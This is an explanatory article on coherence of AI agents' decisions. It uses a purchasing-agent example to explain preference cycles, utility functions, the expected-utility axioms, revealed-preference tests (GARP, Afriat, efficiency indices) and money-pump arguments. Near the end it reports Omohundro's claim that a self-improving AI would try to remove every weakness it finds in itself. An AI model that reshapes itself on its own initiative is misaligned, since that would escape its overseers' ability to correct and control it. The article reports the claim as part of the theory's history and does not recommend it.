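# Goal coherence in AI agents: compatible decisions and intransitive preferences

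## Preferences, goals and rankings: the terms needed

Goal coherence concerns how an agent's separate decisions fit together. Economists and philosophers worked out the idea for human decision-makers, and AI researchers now apply it to software that chooses on someone's behalf. Suppose a company has an AI agent buy its cardboard boxes, and three suppliers, A, B and C, want the business. The agent orders from A when offered A and B, from B when offered B and C, and from C when offered C and A.

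Nothing is obviously wrong with any one of these orders. The trouble starts when a manager asks which supplier is best, because whichever one the manager names, the agent would drop it for one of the other two. Nor do the three orders tell anyone what the agent should do on a day when all three offers arrive together. And if the offers come in one by one, with the agent keeping the one it likes better each time, the last supplier to write always wins. Start with A and B, then add C, and the order goes to C. Start with B and C, then add A, and it goes to A. The timing of the emails settles the matter, which is surely not what the company wanted. (A trader who noticed the pattern could even charge the agent for going round in a circle, a scheme that philosophers call a money pump.)

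This is a different fault from buying badly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes tests of AI shopping agents in which the listings differ in only one respect. For example, one listing is cheaper than its otherwise identical rivals, or has a slightly higher average rating, and the instructions do not mention which attribute matters. A sensible buyer takes the cheaper or better-rated item, so a single choice is enough to expose a mistake. With the box suppliers, the fault shows only when all three choices are compared.

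### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another when both are available. The purchasing agent prefers A to B if it would order from A when it could order from either. Many economists use roughly this meaning and call it "revealed preference". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead mean a judgement that one option is better, which is distinct from the choice and explains it. The behavioural meaning is convenient for AI agents because anyone can record what an agent picks without first deciding whether it makes judgements.

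An agent is indifferent between two options when it treats them as equally good. For example, it might be indifferent between two suppliers that sell the same box at the same price on the same terms. Formal treatments define preference and indifference using a single relation, "at least as good as". An agent is indifferent between A and B when it regards each as at least as good as the other. It prefers A to B when it regards A as at least as good as B but does not regard B as at least as good as A.

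Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that picks recycled card over new card, and new card over plastic, satisfies it by picking recycled card over plastic. The formal version uses "at least as good as", so it also requires an agent that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, to be indifferent between A and C. A preference cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The box-buying agent has such a cycle, which is the clearest way to violate transitivity.

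Completeness is the condition that, for every pair of options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with complete preferences over forty suppliers, for example, can compare any two of them. How demanding this is depends on the options and on what "preference" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts investment portfolios, which are all rather alike, with a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, which a thoughtful person might not be able to rank. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, and the agent has to choose something, completeness holds automatically. If they are judgements, an agent may have a preference gap, meaning a pair of options that it neither ranks nor treats as equally good, and philosophers dispute whether such gaps are irrational.

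A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0.5, because only their order matters at this stage. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The box-buying agent has no utility function, since A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's. The core requirement for a set of decisions to be coherent is likewise that a single ranking of the options could produce all of them.

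A utility function is an observer's numerical record of an agent's ranking. "Utility" in this sense does not mean pleasure, so a thermostat-like program with no feelings could have a utility function, and the program need not store or consult the numbers. A utility function also does not imply a single aim. An agent's ranking of suppliers might reflect price, delivery time and the factory's safety record, and a single column of numbers could still record the result. The numbers describe only one agent's ranking, so if one agent's function gives supplier A an 80 and another's gives it a 10, it does not follow that the first agent values A more.

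### Goals as rankings of outcomes

People usually describe an agent by its goals. Unlike a ranking, a goal sounds like something that is either met or not. For example, the boxes either arrive by Friday or they don't. AI planning systems long treated goals this way, as conditions that divide possible outcomes into those that satisfy the goal and those that fail it. Wellman and Doyle (1991) argued in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that this division is too crude for choosing between plans, because it gives no reason to pick one successful plan over another and no guidance when no plan can succeed.

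Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many it has, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Some of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than some in which it has no bananas. Yet a planner that considers only the goal would count any plan that gets the monkey bananas as a success, however badly off it leaves the monkey.

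Wellman and Doyle's remedy was to define goals in terms of preferences. A condition is a goal for an agent if, with everything else held fixed, the agent ranks an outcome where the condition holds at least as high as the matching outcome where it fails. It is a goal in the strict sense if the agent also ranks the first outcome higher in at least one such comparison. So "boxes by Friday" is a strict goal of the purchasing agent if, at the same price and quality, it never ranks late delivery above delivery by Friday and sometimes ranks it below. The agent can still accept a late delivery that is much cheaper.

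The definition also separates real goals from things that only look like goals. Someone may prefer to wear a raincoat when it rains and not to wear one when it is dry. If the weather is described separately, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because the preference changes with the weather. Staying dry is a better candidate, and Wellman and Doyle suggest looking for deeper goals of that sort.

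A list of goals is a convenient but partial description of an agent's ranking of outcomes. Suppose an agent has two goals: delivery by Friday and a bill under $500. Other things equal, an outcome that meets both ranks at least as high as an outcome that meets only one. But the list does not determine whether an on-time delivery that costs more than $500 ranks above a late one that costs less. The goals pick out a single best action only once we add how much each matters relative to the other.

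### Lotteries and the four axioms

So far every option has had a certain result, but suppliers miss deadlines. Decision theorists model a risky option as a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and to compare lotteries they need numbers that record more than order. Take a coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. If only the order matters, though, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and then the second flip looks better. The numbers have to capture how far apart the options are, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, saw that choices between lotteries can reveal this. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam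 at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offer Bangkok for certain against a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The calculation behind this is expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $O_k$ and $u(O_k)$ is its utility. For the traveller's lottery, that gives $\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$.

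Why should anyone evaluate lotteries by this particular average? Von Neumann and Morgenstern approached the matter from the other end. They laid down four conditions on preferences between lotteries, now known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
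3. Continuity. If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence. If B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with the same third option.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the proofs of both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs.

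Continuity and independence both have critics. Continuity seems to imply that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people deny this, but the same people would accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

A famous case against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first choice is between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. This switch violates independence. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so they should not affect the decision, and the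 remaining tickets pay the same in both choices. Yet the people who switch do not seem foolish, since trying for the $2,500 means giving up a certainty only in the first choice.

Only two of the axioms, transitivity and completeness, matter much for the box-buying agent, because its cycle involves no chance. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar division for artificial agents in general. On its account, an agent that violates continuity or independence can still decide what to do, though its decisions may shift in odd ways as its probability estimates change, whereas an agent needs completeness and transitivity to choose actions at all. That seems too strong for completeness, since Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does without it.

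### From economics to artificial agents

In the eighteenth century, Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that people might maximise expected utility rather than expected money. They were trying to explain the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble whose average payout is infinite but which hardly anyone would pay much to enter. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on reinforcement learning (training software by reward), traces the idea from there to Ramsey, who gave the first axiomatic treatment in 1926, and then to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem dates from 1944. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are given in advance. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences are suitably orderly, one can recover from them both a utility function and a set of probabilities that represents the agent's beliefs.

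AI was slow to adopt decision theory. The economist Herbert Simon had objected in 1955 that the theory ignored how decisions get made, and proposed that agents look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Early planning programs used pass-or-fail goals. Wellman and Doyle name a 1977 paper by Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull, subtitled "The hungry monkey", as perhaps the earliest and best-known attempt to bring decision theory into AI planning. In 1988 Horvitz, Breese and Henrion reported renewed interest in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, and attributed it partly to the limits of older AI reasoning techniques and partly to decision-theoretic methods that computers could run. In 2015 *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* described Savage's version as "the de facto theory of rationality" in AI and reinforcement learning.

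Expected utility theory, a tool for designing agents, also became a basis for predicting them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out the reasoning and raises doubts about it. If rationality requires maximising expected utility, and intelligence implies rationality, then a sufficiently intelligent machine acting on human values must eventually reshape those values into a utility function. The theorems do not establish either premise. They show how to represent preferences that already satisfy the axioms, but not why an agent should have such preferences. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds two difficulties in applying the theorems to real systems. Preferences can be incomplete, and expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the outcomes are whole histories of what the agent did.

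Economists have begun to study how AI systems choose. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that first interprets the set of options it faces, then chooses from the options as it interpreted them. In one version of the model, an observer who sees only the AI's choices can recover just part of its ranking. With three options x, y and z, for example, the observer may not be able to tell whether the AI ranks z above the other two, between them or below them. In a second version, which places stricter conditions on how the AI chooses, the observer can recover the whole ranking.

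## When a set of decisions is logically compatible

We can easily see that no single ranking is consistent with all the agent's orders when there are only three suppliers. With forty suppliers and several hundred orders, nobody could tell by looking whether such a ranking exists, so we need a definition that a person or a program can check step by step.

The definition treats each decision as a constraint on a utility function $u$. If the agent prefers A to B, then $u(A) > u(B)$ must hold. A set of decisions is compatible, or coherent, when at least one utility function satisfies every constraint.

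Logicians similarly call a set of sentences consistent when some possible situation makes all of them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an example of three inconsistent beliefs: you are a great cook, great cooks never overcook eggs, and you have overcooked the eggs. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to D. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 satisfy all three constraints, so the decisions are compatible. Now suppose the agent also prefers D to B. The constraints then require

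$$u(B) > u(C) > u(D) > u(B),$$

which would make $u(B)$ larger than itself. Changing the numbers cannot help. Yet any two of the three decisions in this cycle are compatible. B over C and C over D fit the ranking B, C, D. C over D and D over B fit C, D, B. D over B and B over C fit D, B, C. An auditor who compared the orders two at a time would find nothing wrong. Dropping any one of the three also repairs the set, so the conflict alone does not tell the auditor which order was the mistake.

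A compatible set of decisions usually fits more than one ranking of the options. If we know only that the agent prefers A to B and C to D, six of the twenty-four possible rankings of the four options fit. Finding numbers that fit the decisions therefore shows that a ranking could explain them, but not that the agent uses the particular ranking those numbers give.

### The no-cycle theorem

For a finite set of options, some assignment of numbers satisfies every constraint exactly when the agent's preferences contain no cycle. The preferences need not be complete, because the constraints come only from preferences the agent has shown. If it has shown no preference between two options, either can have the higher number.

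Half of the proof is the argument just given: the constraints around a cycle of any length would make some number larger than itself.

For the other half, suppose there is no cycle. From any option $x$, we can build a chain downwards by adding an option that $x$ beats, then an option that one beats, and so on. Without a cycle, the chain can't repeat an option, so it must end. Let $u(x)$ be the number of options in the longest chain that starts at $x$. If the agent prefers $x$ to $y$, putting $x$ in front of the longest chain from $y$ gives a chain one option longer, so $u(x)$ is at least $u(y) + 1$ and the constraint holds. For the decisions A over B, B over C and C over D, this gives A, B, C and D the values 4, 3, 2 and 1.

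The restriction to finitely many options matters. An agent might compare suppliers by defect rate and use price only to break exact ties, with both measured on a continuous scale. Its preferences contain no cycle, but no utility function represents them. Such a function would have to give each of uncountably many defect rates its own interval of the number line, and only countably many intervals can fit there without overlapping.

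The theorem also gives a quick method for finding a cycle. Draw a dot for each option and an arrow from the preferred option to the other one in every decision. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (2015) uses the same kind of picture for consumers' purchases. Then:

1. Find an option that no arrow leaves. Give it the lowest unused number, and delete it together with the arrows that point to it.
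2. Repeat. If this uses up all the options, the numbers satisfy every constraint.
3. If at some stage every remaining option has an arrow leaving it, start at any of them and follow the arrows. With finitely many options the route must eventually come back to one it has visited, and the options from there onwards form a cycle.

With the original three decisions, the method removes D, C, B and A in that order. If the agent also prefers D to B, every option has an arrow leaving it. Following the arrows from A gives A, B, C, D, B, so the cycle is B, C, D and does not include A. The number of steps grows linearly with the number of options plus the number of decisions. Either result is easy for others to check, because the method produces either a list of numbers or a cycle.

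If the agent has a strict preference on every pair of options, a tester need only check groups of three to find out whether its preferences contain a cycle. Suppose the shortest cycle had four or more members, and let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be three consecutive ones, with $x$ preferred to $y$ and $y$ to $z$. If the agent prefers $z$ to $x$, these three already form a cycle. If it prefers $x$ to $z$, leaving out $y$ gives a shorter cycle. Either case contradicts the assumption that the shortest cycle had at least four members. When preferences on some pairs are missing, checking groups of three can miss a cycle. For example, if the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but nobody has asked about A against C or B against D, there is a cycle of four but none of three.

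An agent that decides every pair of options by tossing a coin can still be coherent by accident. With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of choice are coherent. With four options it is 24 out of 64, and with five it is 120 out of 1,024. With ten options, about one pattern in ten million is coherent. Such an agent would therefore pass a test with three options three-quarters of the time, but would almost never pass a full test with ten.

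### What indifference adds

Indifference can also create a conflict. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The strict preferences don't form a cycle, but no numbers satisfy $u(A) > u(B)$, $u(B) > u(C)$ and $u(A) = u(C)$ together.

To catch such cases, we can add a weaker arrow that means "at least as good as". Indifference between A and C becomes two weak arrows, one in each direction. The decisions are then compatible exactly when no loop of arrows contains a strict arrow. A loop made only of weak arrows is allowed, because we can give every option on it the same number. The earlier proof still works if we first merge the options on each weak loop into one.

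The same idea covers choices from longer menus. Suppose we know every option the agent would accept from each menu. Then each accepted option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and strictly better than anything the agent would reject. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that, for options of any kind, the accepted options are the top-ranked options on each menu under some complete and transitive ranking exactly when no loop of these comparisons contains a strict one. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes his theorem.

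A sensible agent can fail this stricter test. Suppose the purchasing agent ignores price differences of a cent or less. It is indifferent between boxes at \$1.00 and \$1.01, and between boxes at \$1.01 and \$1.02, but it prefers \$1.00 to \$1.02. No utility function fits these preferences, although most companies would be happy with the agent. For purchases, Dziewulski and colleagues report that if the strict comparisons alone contain no cycle, one can describe the agent as maximising a utility function up to a margin of error. A tester who finds a cycle should therefore check whether it depends on near-ties.

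### Purchases, GARP and Afriat's theorem

Buyers often choose quantities within a budget, and a single purchase can give information about many alternatives. Suppose the agent buys packs of boxes and rolls of tape. In March, a pack costs \$1 and a roll costs \$2, and the agent buys one pack and two rolls. In April, the prices are swapped, and it buys two packs and one roll. It spends \$5 each time.

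| | Price of a pack | Price of a roll | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | \$1 | \$2 | 1 pack, 2 rolls | \$5 | \$4 |
| April | \$2 | \$1 | 2 packs, 1 roll | \$5 | \$4 |

In March the agent could have bought the April basket and spent the remaining dollar on another pack. If it always prefers more, its March purchase requires $u(1,2) > u(2,1)$. In April it could have bought the March basket and another roll, which requires $u(2,1) > u(1,2)$. The two purchases conflict, even though nobody asked the agent to compare the baskets.

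The assumption that the agent likes having more, or something like it, is essential. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a buyer who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything, so a utility function that gives every basket the same number explains every possible set of purchases. Economists usually make the weaker assumption of local non-satiation, which means that close to any basket there is another that the buyer likes better.

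At purchase $t$, the agent buys basket $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, so basket $x_s$ would have cost $p_t \cdot x_s$. If $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$, the agent could have afforded $x_s$, so $x_t$ must be at least as good. If $x_s$ was strictly cheaper, $x_t$ must be strictly better. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any loop of these comparisons that contains a strict one. This is the same condition as the one for indifference, except that the arrows come from prices.

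A buyer who maximises such a utility function obviously satisfies GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that explains them all. The proof finds a utility number $u_t$ and a positive multiplier $\lambda_t$ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

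For March and April, these inequalities would require April's number to be lower than March's by at least $\lambda_{\text{March}}$, and March's to be lower than April's by at least $\lambda_{\text{April}}$. Both multipliers are positive, so this is impossible. When the purchases do satisfy GARP, the numbers exist, and Dziewulski and colleagues construct them by sorting the purchases according to their longest chains, much as in the no-cycle proof. The utility of any basket $x$ is then

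$$U(x) = \min_t \left[\, u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \,\right].$$

If the agent could have afforded a basket $y$ at purchase $t$, then $y$ costs no more than $x_t$, so the expression in brackets for that purchase is at most $u_t$. $U(y)$ is therefore also at most $u_t$. The inequalities ensure that $U(x_t)$ equals $u_t$, so the agent could not have done better than $x_t$.

This construction produces a utility function that increases with quantity and has no jumps. The function is also concave, which means that the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Economists often build these properties into their models, and the theorem shows that any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP is consistent with them.

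He and Hu (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* that the test requires only knowing whether each alternative basket cost less than, the same as or more than the one the agent bought. Their version drops the multipliers and gives each of the $n$ purchases a single number. If April's basket cost less in March than the one the agent bought then, April's number must be lower than March's by at least $1/(n+1)$. If the two baskets cost the same, April's number must be no higher. If April's basket cost more, April's number may be higher by up to $n/(n+1)$, a limit loose enough that it never creates a conflict on its own. If there are only two purchases, and March's basket also cost less in April than the one bought then, each number would have to be at least a third lower than the other, which is impossible. The test is now very nearly the original problem of fitting numbers to pairwise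 decisions.

Shoppers who can buy only whole items are an exception. Suppose an agent buys one unit of a good for \$3 when a rival good costs \$2, and later buys one unit of the rival for \$3 when the first good costs \$2. These purchases violate GARP, but a buyer who cares only about the number of items could make them, because the dollar saved by choosing the cheaper good would not have bought anything. Dziewulski and colleagues note that the exception disappears if the buyer also spends money on at least one good sold in any amount, because the saved dollar could then buy more of that good. The March and April purchases conflict even if items are sold only whole, because in March \$5 would have bought three packs and one roll, which is strictly better than the April basket.

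With only two goods, checking purchases two at a time is enough to establish GARP. With three or more, purchases can form longer cycles even when every pair is compatible, so the number of goods affects how much a test can reveal.

### Measuring how far purchases conflict

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real shoppers often fail it. In 1973 Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how badly they fail. For a fraction $e$ between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that the buyer likes the chosen basket at least as much as another only if the other basket would have cost at most $e$ times what the buyer spent. Lowering $e$ discards comparisons. The index is the highest $e$ at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

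In both March and April, the agent spent \$5 when the other month's basket cost \$4. At any $e$ above 0.8, both comparisons count as strict, and they conflict. At 0.8 both become ties, which don't conflict, so the index is 0.8.

The agent seems to have wasted 20% of its money here. If it had bought the April basket in March and the March basket in April, it would have spent \$8 instead of \$10. The match between that 20% and the agent's score of 0.8 is partly luck. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) describes a buyer who spends \$1 on each of two baskets and also scores 0.8, but swapping those purchases would have cut the total from \$2 to \$1.30, a saving of 35%.

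Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the index more carefully in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Roughly, a score of 0.8 means that there is a utility function for which every purchase was at least as good as any basket more than 20% cheaper. It also means that, for every well-behaved utility function, the buyer could have reached the same utility for almost 20% less on at least one occasion. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index. Their disagreement with Echenique is smaller than this sounds, since Echenique recommends the wording in an earlier version of their paper and objects mainly to looser descriptions in terms of wasted income.

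Using the index to rank agents is harder to defend. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between two sets every period. Both score 0.8. The index depends on how costly the worst conflicts are, so it is a poor measure of how often they occur.

The Houtman–Maks index is instead the largest share of purchases that can be kept without any conflict, which is one half for March and April. Finding a cycle is quick, but finding the fewest purchases to drop is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. He and Hu make the problem easier to solve in practice with a formulation whose size grows in proportion to the number of purchases, while the best earlier formulation grew with the square of that number.

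*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using these tests on AI systems. A tester would give a model a role and a budget, vary the prices, and compute the efficiency index of its purchases. The tester doesn't have to decide in advance what the model should buy. If the purchases satisfy GARP, they are consistent with maximising some utility function, and no further test of the same purchases could show otherwise. Researchers have already tried budget tests of this kind on language models.

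The index can be a perfect 1 even when the purchases violate GARP. This would happen if the other basket had cost exactly \$5 in March and \$4 in April, because any $e$ below 1 would discard the March comparison. Andrews shows that such ties in cost have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, and the model spends its whole budget and treats each problem separately.

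### Why a cycle counts as a failure

The comparison between preferences and logic goes back at least to Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey treated the laws of probability as laws of consistency for beliefs held with more or less confidence, extending what formal logic does for full beliefs. He measured those beliefs through preferences between bets, so a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would also break conditions on preference such as transitivity.

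Bruno de Finetti later proved a theorem of the same form as the no-cycle theorem. A set of stated probabilities is consistent with some probability distribution exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. For example, suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. It would pay \$0.60 for a ticket that returns \$1 if it rains and \$0.60 for a ticket that returns \$1 if it doesn't, so it would spend \$1.20 and always get back \$1. Andrews also suggests using de Finetti's theorem to test AI systems.

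Still, a preference cycle is different from a contradictory belief. The three statements about which supplier the box-buying agent picks from each pair are all true. A contradiction arises only if we also assume that a single ranking determines the agent's orders, and that assumption needs justification.

If preferences are judgements about which option is better, and "better than" is transitive, then someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A holds inconsistent beliefs. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that "better than" is transitive, and it does not apply to a program that picks suppliers without making such judgements.

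Philosophers place such cases under structural rationality, which concerns how attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with substantive rationality, which concerns whether there are good reasons for each attitude. Its example is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief is silly, but they can agree that Ravi should not hold both. Similarly, two managers who disagree about the best supplier can agree that something is wrong with the three orders.

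This describes the fault without explaining it, and an explanation that covers every kind of incoherence has been hard to find. John Broome, who has written extensively on these requirements, defends them one at a time, largely by appeal to intuition, and regrets having no general method for identifying them. Alex Worsnip tries to give a general account in *What is (in)coherence?* He argues that attitudes are incoherent when it is part of what they are that anyone who holds them together tends to give one up on becoming fully aware of having them all. People manage to be incoherent because they often lack this awareness. Worsnip imagines a philosopher planning a Saturday who prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article. Each preference seems natural while the philosopher is thinking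 about only two of the options, but all three should be hard to keep once the philosopher is fully aware of them.

*What (in)coherence is not* (2022), a reply to this account, objects that it cannot assess every combination of attitudes and that it counts an agent as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. The account is also awkward to apply to AI agents. If the purchasing agent could inspect its three dispositions and showed no tendency to change any of them, the account would seem to imply that they were never preferences in the full sense. That may be true of a simple program, but its orders would still be a problem for the company.

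Another view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Benjamin Kiesewetter among others, is that a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational when, whatever the circumstances, there is insufficient reason for at least one of them. This view fits the purchasing agent. The company has some ranking of the suppliers, even if nobody has written it down. Whatever that ranking is, at least one of the three orders goes against it, unless the company considers all three suppliers equally good. A manager can therefore know that the agent has made a mistake without knowing which order was wrong.

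The exception for equally good suppliers matches a standard objection to the view. Suppose you have good enough reasons to go to the supermarket but also good enough reasons to stay at home, and you can get there only by bike. You may intend to go, and you may decide not to get on the bike, but it seems irrational to do both. Your reasons permit either choice, so they do not explain why the combination is irrational. Likewise, if the suppliers are equally good, each of the three orders is acceptable, and the orders alone would not show that the agent had done anything wrong. If the agent has strict preferences that form a cycle, the fault is in the combination of preferences. One way to show this is to show that the agent would pay to switch from one supplier to the next until it was back with the first.

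### Coherent goals can still be bad

Coherence does little to constrain what an agent wants. If we reverse all of an agent's pairwise preferences, so that it prefers B to A wherever it preferred A to B, every arrow in the graph turns round, but a graph without cycles still has none. So if an agent that always chooses the safest factory is coherent, one that always chooses the most dangerous factory is too, and a test for cycles can't distinguish them. Andrews makes the same point about the formal conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. A model could satisfy all of them and still have terrible beliefs and aims, so developers need other ways to judge and train it.

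Becoming more coherent can make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, and could become coherent either by giving up the plan to kill Jay or by deciding to use the cleaver.

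## Why a preference cycle is incoherent: the money pump

The no-cycle theorem shows that no utility function fits a preference cycle. Someone who doesn't care about utility functions can dismiss this objection, but two others are harder to ignore because they concern what the agent does. A cycle leaves the agent without a best option when A, B and C are all available, and it exposes the agent to a series of trades that is certain to lose money.

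Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, illustrate a preference cycle with Mr. S., who can become a full professor at \$5,000, an associate professor at \$5,500 or an assistant professor at \$6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank outweighs a \$500 difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because \$1,000 is enough to outweigh the rank. Each comparison looks reasonable. Davidson and colleagues hold that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because for each job, he prefers one of the others.

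Johan Gustafsson argued in 2013 that a preference cycle can be shown to be incoherent without any trades, as Piper (2014) reports in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*. If Mr. S. is offered all three jobs once, he has to take one while preferring another. Piper disagrees, arguing that if preferences show only in choices and Mr. S. makes just one choice, then the job he takes is the one he most prefers, and a cycle can appear only across several choices. That would follow if a preference were nothing more than a single act of choosing. Davidson and colleagues lean towards treating a preference as a lasting disposition and particular choices as evidence of it. Otherwise, they point out, nobody could establish a person's ranking of more than two options. On this reading Gustafsson is right, because a person can have all three dispositions before anyone offers anything.

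How bad it is to lack a best option depends on the rule the agent uses to choose. The obvious rule is never to take an option when you prefer another available one, but this forbids all three jobs. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers a weaker rule that rejects an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. The assistant professorship beats the full professorship, but it loses to the associate post, which the full professorship beats. So the full professorship survives, and by the same reasoning all three jobs do. The weaker rule therefore lets Mr. S. pick any of them, but he will still want to swap his pick for another job, and he can lose money through such swaps.

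### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose the purchasing agent holds a contract with supplier A and has \$100 to spend on switching suppliers. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay \$1 to exchange a contract for one it prefers. A broker makes three offers.

| Trade | Contract afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | \$100 |
| Give up A and \$1 for C | C | \$99 |
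| Give up C and \$1 for B | B | \$98 |
| Give up B and \$1 for A | A | \$97 |

The agent wanted each trade, yet it now has the contract it started with and \$3 less. Ignoring the broker would have left it with the same contract and more money, so accepting all three offers was a dominated strategy. If its preferences stay the same as its money runs down, the broker can run the cycle 33 times and leave it with \$1.

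An agent with coherent preferences can't lose money like this. Suppose a utility function $u$ over contracts and money represents its preferences, and the agent accepts only trades that it prefers. To accept all three, it would need

$$u(A, 100) < u(C, 99) < u(B, 98) < u(A, 97),$$

but it prefers having A and \$100 to having A and \$97, so it must turn down at least one of the offers. The same holds for any finite series of trades, and it holds even if the agent has no idea what the next offer will be.

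### From job offers to pizza

Davidson and colleagues say their example was inspired by Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. They first argue that Mr. S. has no rational choice, then introduce a department head who takes bribes. Mr. S. pays \$25 to move from assistant to associate professor and another \$25 to become a full professor. As he starts to walk away, the head remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and can arrange that too. The story ends there. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant it to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free, and Piper also reads it as an illustration of a fault they had already identified. The term "money pump" and the now standard version of the argument, in which the agent ends up where it began, both date from 1965.

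The argument later became standard in discussions of advanced AI. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Even without a trader to exploit them, this person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. Omohundro adds that rivals will look for such faults and exploit them, so markets and natural selection tend to remove the faults that someone is currently exploiting. On this view, a self-improving AI would go further and try to remove every weakness it could find in itself, unless doing so took too many resources.

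In a better-known version, someone whose preferences run in a circle between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, credits this remark to Omohundro. *Coherence theorems*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, repeats it with Oakland in place of Berkeley and money in place of time.

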